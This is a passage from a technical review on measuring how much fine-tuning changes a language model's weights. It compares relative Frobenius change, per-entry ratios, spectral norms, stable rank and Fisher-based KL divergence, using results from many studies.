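Developers often merge a LoRA update into the base weights before releasing a model, and rounding the merged weights can erase much of a small update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this for an adapter trained on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. In bfloat16 (BF16), a weight must change by roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of its size to reach the next value, and only 2.6% of the weights did. Even less of the update survived in NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which uses coarser 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

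| Weights compared with the base model | Norm of the change | Relative parameter change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum of base weights and update | 0.1231 | $9.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| After rounding to BF16 | 0.0419 | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| After rounding to the compressed formats | 0.0082 | $6.1\times10^{-6}$ |

The same adapter therefore has three values that differ by up to a factor of 15. The share of the update lost to rounding also depends on the update's size. At training step 5, 7% of the update's norm survived rounding to BF16, compared with 34% at step 100. A researcher who tests the merged model for side effects should compute the ratio from the merged, rounded weights.

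### Typical readings and the effect of model size

Shiromani measured released checkpoints from several open model families. The supervised fine-tuning stages of Olmo-3-7B moved its weights by 15 to 16%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by only 0.04 to 0.14%, and reinforcement learning moved them by 0.06 to 0.15%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found much smaller weight changes from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Turkoglu and colleagues' image models, the average ratio ranged from about 2% to over 140%. A ratio above 100% means the update is larger than the weights it changed.

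The most useful measurements for comparing model sizes come from Shiromani, who ran the same recipe on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models used the same data, batch size and learning rates, trained for 600 steps, and kept 32-bit master weights.

| Training | Learning rate | Change in 0.5B model | Change in 7B model | 7B relative to 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.13% | 0.13% | 1.0 times |
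| Supervised | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.60% | 0.60% | 1.0 times |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.032% | 0.058% | 1.8 times |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.29% | 0.55% | 1.9 times |

The 7B model is four times as wide as the smaller one. If both models' weights still looked random, the first-step calculation for Adam would predict twice the relative change at the same learning rate. The ratio was close to this for DPO, at 1.9, but only 1.0 for supervised fine-tuning. Each 7B result comes from a single run, so small differences would mean little, but a gap this large at both learning rates is hard to attribute to chance. Identical settings happened to produce the same relative change in both models under supervised fine-tuning but not under DPO, and a researcher could not have known this without measuring the weights.

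A researcher can also use the ratio as a target. Sandha and colleagues recorded it every five steps. In their first run, they tested four checkpoints on coding tasks, and the one with a ratio of $3.1\times10^{-5}$ solved the most. In a second run, on the compressed version of the model, they picked a checkpoint near the same ratio before testing any. They caution that another model might need a different range. To compare models of different sizes, researchers could save frequent checkpoints of each and use those with equal ratios.

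### Path length and displacement

The ratio compares the weights before and after training, so it measures net displacement. The path the weights took can be much longer. If each of 1,000 steps has a relative size of $10^{-3}$, the path length is 100% of the weights' original norm. The displacement is also 100% if all the steps point in the same direction, but only $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.001$, or about 3%, if their directions are random.

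For $T$ steps of relative size $\tau$, if the average cosine similarity between pairs of steps is $c$, the displacement is

$$\rho \approx \tau\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\,c}$$

Even slight agreement between the directions of the steps greatly increases the displacement. With 1,000 steps of $10^{-3}$, an average cosine of 0.01 between steps raises the displacement from 3% to 10%, and a cosine of 0.1 raises it to 32%.

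Displacement can grow even more slowly than it would if the steps pointed in random directions. Shiromani extended two runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 600 to 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Random steps of constant size would have increased displacement by a factor of 4.1. It grew by a factor of 2.8 in supervised fine-tuning, from 0.60% to 1.7%, and 3.8 in DPO, from 0.29% to 1.1%. Later steps may have partly undone earlier ones, or Adam's steps may have shrunk as successive gradients became less aligned. During pretraining, displacement grew roughly as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.42, also below the 0.5 of a random walk. Doubling the length of a run therefore increases the dose, measured in this unit, by much less than a factor of two.

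Reinforcement learning may follow a straighter path. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of training. The fits typically explained about 80% of the variation ($R^2$ near 0.8) in reinforcement learning and about 40% in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. A straight line fitted to a random walk with no drift has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44, so the supervised fine-tuning result is not evidence of even a weak trend. The reinforcement learning result does suggest that many weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

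Two runs can therefore have the same path length but different displacements, or the reverse. Displacement seems the better measure of dose for studying side effects, since a model's behaviour depends on its final weights, not on the path to them. But displacement can miss changes in the middle of a run. A model that moves 2% away from its base and then returns halfway has the same displacement as one that stopped at 1%.

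### An experiment that held the ratio equal across layers

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) controlled relative parameter change directly to explain why fine-tuning alters a network's later layers more than its early ones. The study covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network.

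For each run, Billa passed 290 probe inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and compared its internal activations at seven depths using Procrustes distance. This is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. It is 0 for activations that are identical apart from a rotation and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Billa then fitted a line through the seven distances. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training, meaning that activations changed more at depths closer to the output.

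Later layers might change more because of what they represent, or simply because they receive larger updates. To separate these explanations, Billa let AdamW take a step and then rescaled each layer's update:

$$\Delta W_\ell \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{\Vert W_\ell\Vert}{\Vert\Delta W_\ell\Vert}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 10^{-3}$$

As an experimental control, Billa set each layer's update to 0.1% of that layer's norm at every step, in the direction given by AdamW, to see whether the slope would remain. Billa pooled the matrices within each layer and put the embeddings, final normalisation and output head in a separate group. The idea comes from LARS (2017) and LAMB (2020), two optimisers that Yang You and colleagues designed to keep training stable with very large batches by scaling each layer's step to the norm of its weights.

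On causal language modelling, which is predicting the next token, the result differed between two small models. In OPT-125m the slope rose from 0.208 to 0.296, so larger updates to later layers could not explain the slope. In Pythia-160m it fell from 0.131 to zero. Within each block, OPT feeds the output of attention into a feed-forward network, while Pythia gives both components the same input and adds their outputs.

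| Model | Block design | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

At the larger size, both models kept a positive slope. The gap between the two designs narrowed from 0.296 to 0.166 and changed direction, with Pythia now steeper. (Billa's main text gives the first gap as 0.165, which does not match the slopes in the paper's tables.) Testing only the small models might have led a researcher to conclude that parallel blocks lack any depth pattern of their own. However, it is unclear whether block design, size or some other difference between the two families explains these results, because only one model of each design was tested at each size.

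Pythia-160m's layers changed by different amounts, but a straight line fitted across them has zero slope because the distance rose and then fell. Under the control, it rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40% of the model's depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output.

The control also increased the total dose. Billa chose $\tau$ to produce about the same overall change in activations as ordinary training, but in Pythia-160m the activations changed more at every depth, by a factor of 11 at 40% depth and 1.7 at the output. Some of the difference between the two slopes may therefore come from a larger dose rather than a more even one. The control also equalises path length across layers, but not displacement. Over 15,625 steps, each layer travelled 15.6 times its own norm. Steps in random directions would leave a layer about 12.5% of its norm from where it started, and steps in more similar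 directions would leave it farther away.

Fixing the size of each step can also amplify noise. Billa tested two contrastive objectives, which train a model to give similar representations to different views of the same sentence. In causal models, these objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers. The control scaled up the tiny updates there to match those of the other layers, and the slope stayed positive in only two of eight cases. A smaller batch also makes the direction of each step less reliable, even when the length is fixed. Billa therefore used an effective batch of 32 for both the small and the large models, and researchers who match doses across sizes should also keep the effective batch size equal.

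### Measuring change entry by entry

Some studies divide each weight's change by that weight's original value, $|\Delta w_i| / |w_i|$, and add or average the results. This can give a very different answer from the Frobenius ratio. Take four weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.0001, and move each by 0.001. The Frobenius ratio is 0.12%, while the average of the per-weight ratios is 250%, almost all of it from the last weight, because its original value is close to zero.

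Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, used this measure on LLaMA-3-8B after training it to answer factual questions. In one run with 240 training examples, the 1% of parameters with the largest relative changes accounted for 70.59% of the total. This share was between 70.5% and 71.2% in all ten reported runs, which covered two dataset sizes and five kinds of data. They conclude that fine-tuning concentrates its updates in a small subset of parameters.

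Near-zero denominators alone could produce that result. If 8 billion normally distributed weights all moved by the same distance, the 1% closest to zero would account for about 80% of the total relative change, and the top 20% would account for about 94%. Ye and colleagues measured about 92% for the top 20%. The concentration is therefore weak evidence that most of the movement was in a few parameters, and its stability across datasets would be expected if it came mainly from the base weights.

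Ye and colleagues also showed that this total tracks behaviour poorly. They restored the original values of the parameters with the largest relative changes and retested the model. Restoring the top 1% removed about 71% of the measured change but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. With the top 20% restored, accuracy was between 46% and 62%. Extending this to the top 60% removed only another 7% or so of the measured change, but accuracy fell below 4% in every run. The fine-tuned model therefore needed some parameters that contributed little to the total.

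Averages of this kind are also much larger than Frobenius ratios, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports average relative changes of 12.6% for Qwen3-8B, 26.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.6% for Mistral-7B after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Shiromani's supervised runs changed the weights of a 7B model by 0.6% or less in the Frobenius measure. The training differed, but denominators near zero could account for much of the gap. They could also explain part of the difference between Qwen and the other two models, if fewer of Qwen's weights are close to zero.

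Using the median entry instead of the mean would remove most of this distortion. The median would also stay the same when software folds gains into a matrix, because folding multiplies each weight and its update by the same factor.

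## The spectral norm of the update

Relative parameter change is the same for an update concentrated in one direction and an equally large update spread over thousands of directions. The spectral norm distinguishes them, because it is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. Yang, Simon and Bernstein argue that it is also the right measure for comparing changes in networks of different widths.

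### Why the scale depends on a layer's shape

Yang and colleagues start their argument from how a layer should behave at any width. Suppose a weight matrix maps a vector of $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers (its fan-in) to a vector of $n_{\text{out}}$ numbers (its fan-out).

1. A typical entry of each vector should have a size of about 1, because activation functions work best on numbers of that size. A vector of $n$ such entries has length $\sqrt{n}$, so the input has length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ and the output $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$.
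2. Training should change a typical output entry by an amount that does not depend on width. Otherwise the change would vanish or explode as networks get wider. The change in the output therefore also has a length proportional to $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$.
3. A matrix stretches an input by at most its spectral norm. If the input lies along the direction that $W$ stretches most, the output has length $\Vert W\Vert_2\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$. For this to equal $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$, the spectral norm must be $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$.
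4. The same reasoning applies to the update, which changes the output by $\Delta W$ times the input.

Both norms should therefore scale in the same way:

$$\Vert W\Vert_2 \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad \Vert\Delta W\Vert_2 \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

The argument does not determine the constants of proportionality. The constant for the update grows with the strength of fine-tuning, so it could serve as a unit of dose.

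Steps 3 and 4 assume that inputs line up with the directions a matrix stretches most. This is roughly true for random weights, where a typical input gets at least half the maximum stretch if fan-out is at least as large as fan-in. It is exactly true for an update from a single example, because the gradient has rank one and its input direction is the example's activation vector.

With larger batches, the contributions of different examples could cancel. Yang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with layers 300 units wide. They measured the update's stable rank, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. The stable rank is 1 for a rank-one matrix and could be as high as 300 here. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the inputs.

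They also trained classifiers between 16 and 4,096 units wide on 200 images, using the μP rules. The relative change in activations and the relative spectral change of the middle weight matrix stayed about the same at every width, while the matrix's relative Frobenius change shrank as width grew. The common claim that the weights of very wide networks barely move during training therefore depends on the norm used. The experiment supports the scaling argument, but it used small networks trained from scratch and does not show that the argument holds for a fine-tuned language model.

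### Two versions of the unit

A researcher can divide the update's spectral norm by the factor from the scaling argument or by the spectral norm of the base matrix:

$$s_{\text{shape}} = \frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_2}{\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_2}{\Vert W\Vert_2}$$

The shape-adjusted version, $s_{\text{shape}}$, has a direct interpretation. If the input entries have a root-mean-square size of 1, it is the largest root-mean-square change the update can make to the output entries. (Yang and colleagues' appendix prints the factor upside down in its formula for this norm.)

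The adjustment matters because transformers contain matrices of different shapes. In a feed-forward block that expands a vector from 4,096 to 16,384 entries and then shrinks it back, the factor is 2 for the first matrix and 0.5 for the second. An update with a spectral norm of 0.02 therefore has a shape-adjusted value of 0.01 in the first matrix and 0.04 in the second. Input embeddings need a different factor, $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$, because a token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has length 1 at any vocabulary size.

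The relative version, $s_{\text{rel}}$, stays the same when one matrix is multiplied by 10 and the next is divided by 10 to compensate, while the shape-adjusted version changes. However, $s_{\text{rel}}$ depends on the base matrix's largest singular value, which can be unusual in a pretrained model. If the base weights followed the scaling rule exactly, the two versions would differ only by a constant factor and rank models identically.

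### How a 1% change can also be a 32% change

A square matrix of width 4,096 whose entries are random with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ has a Frobenius norm of about 64 and a spectral norm of about 2. An update with a relative Frobenius norm of 1% has a Frobenius norm of 0.64, but its spectral norm depends on its structure.

| Update | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Relative Frobenius change | Relative spectral change |
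|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| Independent noise | 0.64 | 0.02 | 1% | 1% |

The rank-one update has a single nonzero singular value, while noise spreads the same total over thousands, the largest of which is only 0.02.

The effect on the layer's outputs depends on the input. If an input with entries of about 1 lies along the rank-one update's direction, that update changes each output entry by about 0.64, while the noise update changes each by about 0.01. For a random input, both updates change the outputs by about 0.01, because a random vector has only a small component along any one direction. The Frobenius norm therefore measures the effect on a random input, and the spectral norm measures the largest effect on any input.

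The conversion between the two relative measures depends only on stable rank, written here as $\mathrm{sr}$:

$$\frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_2}{\Vert W\Vert_2} = \frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_F}{\Vert W\Vert_F}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{sr}(W)}{\mathrm{sr}(\Delta W)}}$$

A square random matrix of width $n$ has a stable rank of about $n/4$. At a width of 4,096, the stable rank is about 1,024, and its square root is 32, so a rank-one update with a relative parameter change of 1% has a relative spectral norm of about 32%. At a width of 1,024, the relative spectral norm would be about 16%. Two models with the same relative parameter change can therefore differ by a factor of two in relative spectral change purely because one is four times as wide.

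### Computing the spectral norm

For full fine-tuning, the usual method is power iteration, which finds the largest singular value without computing the others. It starts with a random vector $u$ and repeats two steps:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\Delta W^\top u}{\Vert\Delta W^\top u\Vert}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{\Delta W v}{\Vert\Delta W v\Vert}$$

Each round turns the vectors further towards the direction that $\Delta W$ stretches most, so $u^\top \Delta W v$ approaches the spectral norm. The vectors settle faster when the gap between the two largest singular values is wider. If the second is 90% of the first, 20 rounds shrink its contribution relative to the first by a factor of about 68. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early understates the dose.

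*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) needed only one round per training step because it started from the vector found at the previous step. *PC Layer* (2026) uses the same shortcut in language-model training. A researcher measuring a single finished model has no earlier vector to start from and should repeat rounds until the estimate stops rising. With a series of checkpoints, the vector from one is a good starting point for the next.

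For LoRA, a researcher can find every singular value exactly without building the full update. QR decomposition writes $B$ as $Q_B R_B$, where the columns of $Q_B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R_B$ is a small $r \times r$ matrix. Doing the same for $A^\top$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,Q_B\left(R_B R_A^\top\right)Q_A^\top$$

The two $Q$ matrices do not affect the singular values, so the spectral norm is $\alpha/r$ times the largest singular value of the $r \times r$ matrix in the middle. *W2T* (2026) proves that this gives the same nonzero singular values as decomposing the full product. In its tests, the median time fell from 73 milliseconds to 0.78. According to *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026), the number of operations grows as $(n_{\text{out}}+n_{\text{in}})r^2 + r^3$. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is about 2 million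 operations before constant factors. Decomposing the full product takes about 69 billion, based on the formula in *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026).

Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the update unchanged, so their separate norms don't measure dose. Comparing the base matrix's singular values before and after fine-tuning doesn't work either. If fine-tuning turned an identity matrix into a 90-degree rotation, every singular value would still be 1, but the update would have a spectral norm of 1.41. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning barely changed the singular values of the weights in most of the models it examined, but the updates could still have been large.

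### How Muon limits the spectral size of each step

The optimiser Muon, introduced in 2024, directly controls the spectral norm of each step. Any gradient matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds its singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the corresponding directions. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) describes how Muon replaces all the singular values with 1 and steps along $UV^\top$. In practice, Muon does this to a running average of gradients. Before any adjustment for shape, a step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore has spectral norm $\eta$ at every width. Under Adam, the spectral norm of a step depends on width and on how the signs of the gradient are arranged.

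Muon only approximates $UV^\top$, because computing it exactly at every step would be slow. It uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which applies a polynomial to the matrix several times. With PyTorch's default coefficients, one application turns a singular value of 1 into about 0.70, and the next turns that into about 1.11, so values hover around 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that very small singular values never get close to 1.

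The documentation page for PyTorch's *Muon* lists three ways to adjust the learning rate for a matrix's shape, and only one matches the scaling argument. The table gives the shape-adjusted spectral norm of one ideal step, in multiples of $\eta$:

| Adjustment | 4,096 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 16,384 | 16,384 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (the default) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matched to AdamW's typical entry size | 12.8 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
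| Spectral | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the AdamW-matched option, the value for a square matrix also grows with width, from 6.4 at 1,024 to 12.8 at 4,096. So a researcher who fine-tunes two models with Muon at the same learning rate may give the wider one larger steps.

Limiting the spectral norm of each step also limits the norm of the total update. Ignoring weight decay, 1,000 ideal steps with a spectral norm of $10^{-4}$ each can produce an update with a spectral norm of at most 0.1. The actual norm will be smaller if the steps point in different directions, so the settings give only an upper bound, and the researcher still has to measure the norm. Bounding the steps also may not make learning rates transfer between widths. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) reports that Muon's best learning rate still drifted noticeably with width, even under μP, and points out that Muon constrains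 the updates but not the weights.

### One large direction or many moderate ones

The spectral norm of an update is its largest singular value, so it doesn't depend on the others. Suppose one update has one nonzero singular value, equal to 0.1, and another has 100 of them, all equal to 0.1. Both have a spectral norm of 0.1, but the second has ten times the Frobenius norm and changes the layer's output ten times as much for a random input.

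Muon makes this problem worse because it gives every direction in a step about the same size. In the 4,096-wide example, an ideal Muon step of 1% by the relative spectral measure is 2% by the Frobenius measure, while a rank-one step with the same spectral norm is about 0.03% by the Frobenius measure. *Mousse* (2026) describes this as a property of Muon's constraint, which limits movement along any single direction but allows a much larger total update. Two models fine-tuned with different optimisers could therefore have equal spectral doses and very different amounts of total change. Reporting the stable rank or the Frobenius norm alongside the spectral norm would show this difference.

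### Whether real inputs line up with the update

The spectral norm also overstates an update's effect if the model's actual inputs do not lie along its strongest direction. Kosson and colleagues express the relationship in terms of relative parameter change. For a layer with inputs $X$ and outputs $Y = WX$, using Frobenius norms throughout,

$$\frac{\Vert\Delta Y\Vert}{\Vert Y\Vert} = \frac{a_{\Delta W}}{a_W}\cdot\frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert}{\Vert W\Vert}$$

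where $a_{\Delta W}$ and $a_W$ measure how well the inputs line up with the update and with the weights. If a rank-one update lines up perfectly and the weights are random, the ratio of the two is $\sqrt{n}$, or 64 at a width of 4,096. In their pretraining runs, the ratio quickly fell to about 1 at both widths, which would make the Frobenius measure the more consistent unit. They trace the fall to batches that are large compared with the model's width.

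Other measurements fall in between. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* tracked how well activations aligned with the current weights in 1.9-billion-parameter models, and found intermediate values that changed throughout training. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that a "mid alignment" assumption fitted its measurements, and scales the learning rate as $n^{-3/4}$. For random base weights, this is halfway between $n^{-1/2}$, which keeps the relative Frobenius change of a step constant, and $n^{-1}$, which keeps the relative spectral change of a rank-one step constant.

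*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for measuring updates by their spectral norm. In one layer of a 94-million-parameter model with factorised weights, the spectral norm of AdamW's updates and the change in activations both grew explosively. When the optimiser bounded the spectral norm, the change in activations stayed bounded too.

All these results come from pretraining, and most concern individual steps instead of the total update. For a fine-tuned model, a researcher can measure alignment directly by running prompts through the base model, recording the inputs $x$ to each matrix and averaging

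$$\frac{\Vert\Delta W x\Vert}{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_2\,\Vert x\Vert}$$

The average is 1 if every input lies along the update's strongest direction. It is about 1/64 for a rank-one update of width 4,096 and random inputs. If the average differs between a small and a large model, equal spectral norms do not imply equal changes in their layers' outputs.

### Combining layers

A change in one layer alters the inputs to the next, which has its own update. If $h$ is a layer's input and $\Delta h$ is the change it inherits from earlier layers, its output changes by

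$$\Delta W h + W\Delta h + \Delta W \Delta h$$

These terms can reinforce or cancel each other. In a simple chain of 32 layers, each with a relative spectral change of 1%, the total change is at most about 37%, since $1.01^{32} \approx 1.37$. If the layers' contributions point in random directions, the total is closer to 6%. For a 16-layer chain, the figures are 17% and 4%. Real transformers add each block's output to a running total, so neither calculation describes them exactly, but the same median value across matrices can correspond to different total changes in models of different depths.

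Researchers also need a way to combine the matrices' spectral norms into one number. If all the matrices are treated as diagonal blocks of one larger matrix, its spectral norm is the largest of any block, so a single unusual matrix can determine the dose of the whole model. As with relative parameter change, a median with a range is more informative. A more principled method, from Bernstein and Newhouse's *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, assigns each layer a norm suited to its role, then combines the norms step by step according to the network's structure.

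### Outliers in the base matrix

A single large singular value in the base matrix can also distort the relative version of the unit. Suppose most of the matrix's singular values lie below 2, but one is 20. An update with a spectral norm of 0.2 then has a relative value of 1% instead of 10%, although the outlier may be unrelated to the inputs that the update affects.

Some matrices in pretrained models have unusually large singular values, as Staats and colleagues found for query matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank of the query matrices averages 5.8% of the maximum possible, compared with 25.2% for random matrices of the same shape. Their largest singular values are therefore roughly twice those of random matrices with the same Frobenius norm, which roughly halves the relative spectral change. The factor is about 2.6 for the gate matrices in the feed-forward blocks, but only 1.1 for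 the value matrices.

The shape-adjusted version avoids this problem but depends on how the weights are scaled. A compromise is to divide the update's spectral norm by $\Vert W\Vert_F/\sqrt{\min(n_{\text{out}}, n_{\text{in}})}$, the root-mean-square singular value of the base matrix. A single outlier has much less influence on this average, and multiplying the base matrix and its update by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

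### How real updates compare with noise

The worked example compared a rank-one update with pure noise. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured where real updates fall between them. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with shuffled words. Each model had the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens on every dataset. Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit precision so that rounding would not erase small changes.

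The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. For an $m \times n$ random matrix, the expected stable rank is about

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

This is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and more for a rectangular one. The table gives the average stable rank across attention and feed-forward matrices, as a percentage of the maximum:

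| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Update from code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Update from shuffled words | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Base weights | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| Noise | 43.6% | 35.4% |

The updates were far more concentrated than noise, and on average more concentrated than the base weights. But 97.3% of the singular values of Qwen's instruction update were at least 1% as large as the biggest, close to the 99.6% for noise. Both results are possible because the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared Frobenius norm, compared with 0.6% for noise.

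The updates were also far from rank one. Putting the average stable ranks into the conversion formula gives a relative spectral change about 1.4 times the relative Frobenius change for Qwen's instruction update and 2.4 times for SmolLM2's. A rank-one update to random weights at Qwen's width of 896 would give a factor of 15. The first two figures are rough because they use averages over many matrices, but they suggest that the choice of norm matters much less for a whole fine-tuning run than the rank-one example implies.

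The choice between the Frobenius and spectral norms can still affect a comparison. Training Qwen on ordinary and on shuffled Wikipedia text produced updates with nearly equal Frobenius norms, 12.1 and 12.3, but the shuffled-text update was more concentrated, so its spectral norm was roughly 1.5 times as large. When Altaf trained Qwen on 2.7 times as much code, the update became less concentrated. Its Frobenius norm rose by about 60% and its spectral norm by about 46%.

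Comparisons between model sizes depend on how stable rank changes with width. The gap between the two norms widens in larger models if stable rank stays fixed, as in the theory of Yang and colleagues, and stays the same if stable rank grows in proportion to width, as for noise. Altaf also measured 13 pairs of released models, including the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The stable ranks of these two updates averaged 12.4% and 8.2% of the maximum. For square matrices at the models' widths of 1,024 and 4,096, those percentages would mean about 127 and 336 directions, a 2.6-fold increase for a fourfold increase in width. This falls between the two possibilities, but it compares only two model sizes, and their post-training may have differed.

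A low stable rank does not show that a model learned something specific. Altaf trained one Qwen model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same data with half the preference labels swapped at random, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model ranked the better answer higher in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, but their updates had the same Frobenius norm and almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%. Even the difference between two unrelated models can have a stable rank close to that of a fine-tuning update. The main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model was not the parent of the released instruction-tuned model, and the difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for the true parent. Altaf recommends first checking the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which was 0.00 for the wrong parent and 0.995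 for the right one.

Altaf also tested whether an update's singular values determine its effect. Post-training had changed the weights of Qwen3-0.6B by 12.7%. Altaf added two kinds of random update to the base model, each matching the real update's Frobenius norm in every matrix. One was Gaussian noise, and the other had the real update's singular values but random directions.

| Model | Accuracy on school math problems | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
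|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | 18.1 |
| Base plus Gaussian noise | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) | 33.1 |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 33.1 |
| Post-trained model | 64.5% | 50.1 |

The noise had a spectral norm roughly 40% smaller than the randomised copy of the real update, but the two raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, equally. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the Frobenius norm determines the typical effect of an update whose directions are unrelated to the model's inputs. The real update and its randomised copy had the same spectral norm, Frobenius norm and stable rank, yet the real update produced a working assistant and the copy ruined the model's ability to do math. Much of the gap in accuracy probably comes from prompt format, because Altaf tested the post-trained model with its own chat format and the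 randomly altered models with the base model's prompt. With the base model's prompt, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%, and 59% of its answers hit the length limit. Among the answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7–8% for the random updates. The test covered only one small model and one task.

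## Why equal movement of the weights can change behaviour by different amounts

Altaf's randomised copy of a real update matched it in Frobenius norm, spectral norm and stable rank, yet the two had very different effects on the model. An update's effect also depends on curvature, which is how strongly the output probabilities respond when the weights move in a particular direction. Curvature differs between directions within one model, and it differs between models partly because of how they were pretrained.

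### From distance to KL divergence

Let $\Delta$ be the change to all of a model's weights, written as one long vector. Its length is the Frobenius norm of the update, pooled over every matrix. When $\Delta$ is small, the forward KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the base model. The formula is the start of a Taylor series around $\Delta = 0$, and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives the derivation:

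1. The constant term is zero, because any distribution has zero divergence from itself.
2. The first-order term is also zero. The gradient of the divergence at $\Delta = 0$ is $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, averaged over outputs $y$ that the base model itself generates. This average is the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities, and that sum is always 1.
3. The second-order term contains the matrix of second derivatives, which at $\Delta = 0$ equals
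$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)^\top\right]$$

The error left after the second-order term shrinks with the cube of the distance the weights move, as *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) states for classifiers. Reverse KL has the same second-order term as forward KL, so the two are nearly equal for small updates.

The Fisher matrix $F$ has one row and one column for every weight. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the curvature along $v$ is $v^\top F v$. This is the squared rate at which an output's log-probability changes as the weights move along $v$, averaged over many prompts and outputs that the base model generates. The curvature is zero if moving along $v$ does not change any output probability.

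If $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of the update, the formula becomes $\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\Vert\Delta\Vert^2 \kappa$. A displacement of length 0.1 then gives a KL of 0.005 nats where the curvature is 1 and 0.5 nats where it is 100. To get 0.5 nats at a curvature of 1, the weights would have to move ten times as far.

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) rewrites the formula in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The divergence at one token position is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each possible token weighted by its probability. A large change to the logit of a very improbable token therefore has little effect on the divergence, and raising every logit by the same amount has none.

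Unlike distance, the product of squared distance and curvature doesn't depend on the model's parameterization. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains that this is because KL divergence depends only on the distributions. If a new parameterization makes an equivalent update ten times as long, the curvature along it is 100 times lower, so the product stays the same.

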